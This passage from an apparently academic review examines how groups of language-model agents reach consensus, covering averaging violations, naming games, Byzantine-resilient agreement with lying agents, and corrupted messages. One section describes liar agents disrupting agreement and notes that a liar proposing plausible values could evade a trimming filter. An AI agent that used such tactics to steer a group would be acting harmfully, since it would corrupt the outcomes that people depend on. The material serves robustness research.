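When opinions are numbers, the averaging rule makes the much stricter prediction that a new opinion always lies between the opinions that went into it. Dhayalkar tested this on eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt made it appear that the model had already given a probability that some claim was true, then presented a peer's probability and asked for a new one. The test covered 45 claims, seven starting positions, seven peer positions and four ways of wording the peer's message. Including controls with no peer message, this gave 73,080 measurements across the eight models.

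Between 22% and 68% of the updates, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the two opinions. Much of this was drift that also occurred when no peer spoke, but 4% to 38% of the updates left the range in the opposite direction to that drift. When the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer, which no averaging rule can produce, whatever its weights.

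The Friedkin–Johnsen rule that Abedini and colleagues used can explain some of these cases, because an agent's first belief may lie outside the range of current opinions. It is less able to explain updates that go against the model's own drift.

Dhayalkar also ran 640 real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. The gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, whereas under averaging it never widens. Some groups also ended up believing false claims. By the end, groups running on one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the false claims an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.14 for groups running on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

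To study large groups, Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's measurements and used these rules to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The networks' connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average opinion, and Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters.

This claim is too strong, because in averaging theory with symmetric weights, connectivity affects only how fast opinions converge, not the final average. The results conflict with the theory instead because the starting opinions and the share of stubborn agents explained at most 23% of the variation, when they should have explained nearly all of it.

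The simulations also simplify a good deal, since each agent heard one neighbour per round for 30 rounds and the fitted rule kept no record of the conversation beyond the agent's current opinion. The groups of 12 are better evidence, and they show the same ranking. Changing the network moved the final opinion on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. But a group of 12 has little room for the distant camps that slow large networks down. It is also unclear whether much larger models would behave the same way.

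### What the network does change

Passaro and colleagues found that the network affected how quickly simulated agents reached agreement. They ran naming games in which 1,000 to 100,000 agents chose between two words. The agents' choice probabilities came from earlier work, which had extracted them from four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) for every possible memory of the last five exchanges. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when all agents could meet each other and slowest when each had only four random neighbours. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, for QwQ agents choosing between "she" and "he". With 16 neighbours each, QwQ agents took at most 1.8 times as long as when all could meet, whichever word pair they used.

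The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run on every network ended in agreement, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network. This is compatible with Dhayalkar's result, because the network mostly affects how quickly the agents agree, while the model mostly determines which word they agree on.

Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" were an exception. They never agreed when everyone could meet everyone, but they always agreed when each had four random neighbours. They also failed to agree when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every exchange. Keeping the same neighbours let agents settle on a word locally, and in this case local agreement spread.

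More often, local agreement hinders consensus across the whole network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with 16 agents, each a separate instance of Gemini 2.0 Flash with three neighbours. Agents gained 100 points when their letter matched their partner's and lost 50 when it didn't. By the end, pairs matched 85% to nearly 100% of the time on average, depending on the network and on how much agents remembered, but different parts of the network often still used different letters. Centola and Baronchelli's human players, who had four neighbours each, split in much the same way.

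Longer memories made the splits worse. In well-mixed networks, where any two agents were only a few links apart, pairs matched 99.6% of the time when agents remembered two exchanges and 85.2% when they remembered ten. Agents on the bridges between clusters did worst, because they kept hearing conflicting letters.

The behaviour of these agents also gives some support to logit choice. A model described it well by assuming that each agent expected partners to pick each letter as often as its memory showed, then chose by the logit formula according to the points it expected. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini saw 240 of the same histories, they picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% and 94% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

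### Members who lie

Computer scientists have long studied agreement among machines when some of them are faulty and may send anything at all. If every agent can reach every other, an algorithm that guarantees agreement among the honest agents exists if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the size of the group and B the number of faulty members. Three agents with one liar show the difficulty. Ann hears "blue" from Bob, while Carol reports that Bob told her "red". Ann cannot tell whether Bob or Carol is lying.

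*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether language-model agents reach agreement when this condition holds. Fifteen honest agents, running on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while liars pushed towards high or low numbers to stop them agreeing. The condition holds with up to seven liars.

The remedy was an old method, a filter that removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before an honest agent received them. The table shows the share of ten trials in which all honest agents ended on the same number. Temperature sets how random a model's replies are.

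| Temperature | No liars | 2 liars | 2 liars, filtered | 4 liars | 4 liars, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With six liars, unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, not that any set of instructions will work.

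The agents often failed to agree even when nobody was lying, as the first column shows. In a separate comparison, also without liars, removing the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100%. The filter seems to help by narrowing the range of numbers the agents choose from, as well as by keeping out lies.

Trimming also amplifies a majority when there are only two options. If 20 reports show 12 blue and 8 red, removing four of each leaves 8 blue and 4 red, which raises blue's share from 60% to 67%. If agents then copied one of the remaining reports at random, a small lead would grow by a factor of 20/12, or about 1.67, each round. A fully mixed group could then hold a majority up to f = 0.2, although copying without trimming has no noise threshold. A designer can therefore add amplification by trimming reports, even if the agents don't amplify majorities themselves.

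The liars in Anand and Pappas's study were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme numbers. A liar who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past the filter. On a sparser network that met the corresponding condition for up to four liars, agents without the filter already agreed most of the time, so the filter made little difference.

### Messages that go wrong

Lying members are permanent and deliberate, whereas misreports happen at random. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged individual messages in more than 29,000 runs. Their agents worked together on 100 practical tasks, such as fixing software or finding information on a shopping site, rather than trying to match each other. One agent did the work and others planned or checked it.

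The failure rate was 80% among runs that received a faulty message. Failures varied most in whether anyone noticed them. The table shows the share of failures in which work continued with no immediate sign of trouble.

| What happened to the message | Failures that went unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76% |
| The content was wrong | 26% |
| An old message arrived in place of the current one | 10% |
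| A request for work never arrived | 2% |
| The results never reached the checker | 0% |

In practice, a message that has lost some of its content is more like a false report than a missing one, because an agent can notice that a report is missing, but a partial message still looks complete.

Repeating information and sending it by a second route both helped, as they do in theory. In one set of matched runs on administrative tasks, the working agent lost a result partway through. Of the 82 runs in which it later received another table, 74 succeeded, while all 28 runs without one failed. Groups that also sent results directly to the final decision-maker succeeded in 53% of faulty runs, compared with about 3% for the two arrangements without that route. But the direct route carried a copy made before the fault, so by design the fault could not affect it. In a real network, the same fault might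 affect both routes.

Agents can also misread messages that arrive intact. In the naming game that De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran with 150 agents, the listener's model had to decide whether a word was already on its list. If it said yes, both agents dropped all their other words. Let π be the chance of a yes when the word is on the list and φ the chance when it is not. De Nobili and colleagues derived that a large group with two remaining words moves towards agreement if

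3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

An agent that never gives a false yes needs to recognise its own words only a little more than a third of the time.

Results for Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, show the limits of this rule. At the highest temperature it recognised its words about 30% of the time, slightly too little to satisfy the condition, yet its groups agreed within about 10,000 exchanges. At the lowest temperature it recognised them about 75% of the time, but its groups still had not agreed after 175,000 exchanges. The low-temperature agents had each collected over 30 words and had to discard them, while the high-temperature agents never held more than about four. De Nobili and colleagues also suggest that an occasional false yes can break a late deadlock between two words, much as the bots' odd moves did in the colouring game.

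The measured error rates deserve some caution. De Nobili and colleagues asked the model, "Do we add [word] to the list?", and counted yes as an error when the word was new, although yes is a sensible answer to that question. They acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but they did not test any.

### What misreports would probably do

None of these experiments varies the misreport rate f in a game where agents earn points for matching. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closest. Its agents play a stag hunt in which the group succeeds if enough of the publicly reported choices are "stag". The experiment varies the number of corrupted agents rather than the error rate on each link, and all the agents read the same public reports, so they share the same errors. The theory in the earlier sections suggests that false reports should push such a group towards the safe choice.

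For a large, fully mixed group choosing between two equally good labels, the measurements above give very different predictions.

| Description of the agents | Growth of a small lead without noise | Predicted noise threshold f |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka's model | × 1.0 | 0 |
| Three-sample majority, for comparison | × 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4, smallest model, w = 2.52 | × 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4, largest model, w = 3.44 | × 2.7 | 0.32 |

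The Gemma figures are rough because they assume that assertion strengths fitted to mixed groups with three labels also apply with two labels. In Tanaka's model, agents move towards what they hear without exaggerating it, so a large group could never keep a majority. Even a group of 24 would no longer spend most of its time united once f passed about 4%, or a lower value if agents adapted slowly.

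Passaro and colleagues' results allow a more direct estimate for one-sided errors. They planted agents who always said one word in groups of 10,000 that had settled on the other, and found the critical share, the smallest that overturned the group at least half the time. In a fully mixed group that has settled on "blue", an agent hears the same thing whether 10% of members always say "red" or 10% of "blue" reports arrive as "red". The critical share is therefore also the lowest one-sided misreport rate that would overturn the group at least half the time. The table gives the median over the word pairs.

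| Model | Overturning the word the group prefers | Overturning the other word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |

Under the three-sample majority rule, the limit is 11% for either word. GPT-4o agents are about as robust as that rule and most of the others are more robust, but Llama groups easily give up a word they do not already favour. On networks with hubs, the median critical share of stubborn agents was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. False reports of a hub's choice should therefore do more harm than false reports of other agents' choices.

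Studies of GPT-4o fall on both sides of this disagreement. In Tanaka's game, groups of GPT-4o agents agreed about as fast as they would by copying one another, and when agents copy, even a tiny stubborn minority eventually wins. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o groups resisted minorities of 10% or more. The two games differ in their words, their memory lengths and, perhaps most importantly, their incentives, since only the agents that Passaro and colleagues got their probabilities from had scored points for matching. If the incentive is what makes agents exaggerate the majority, a sentence in the prompt could determine whether a group withstands false reports.
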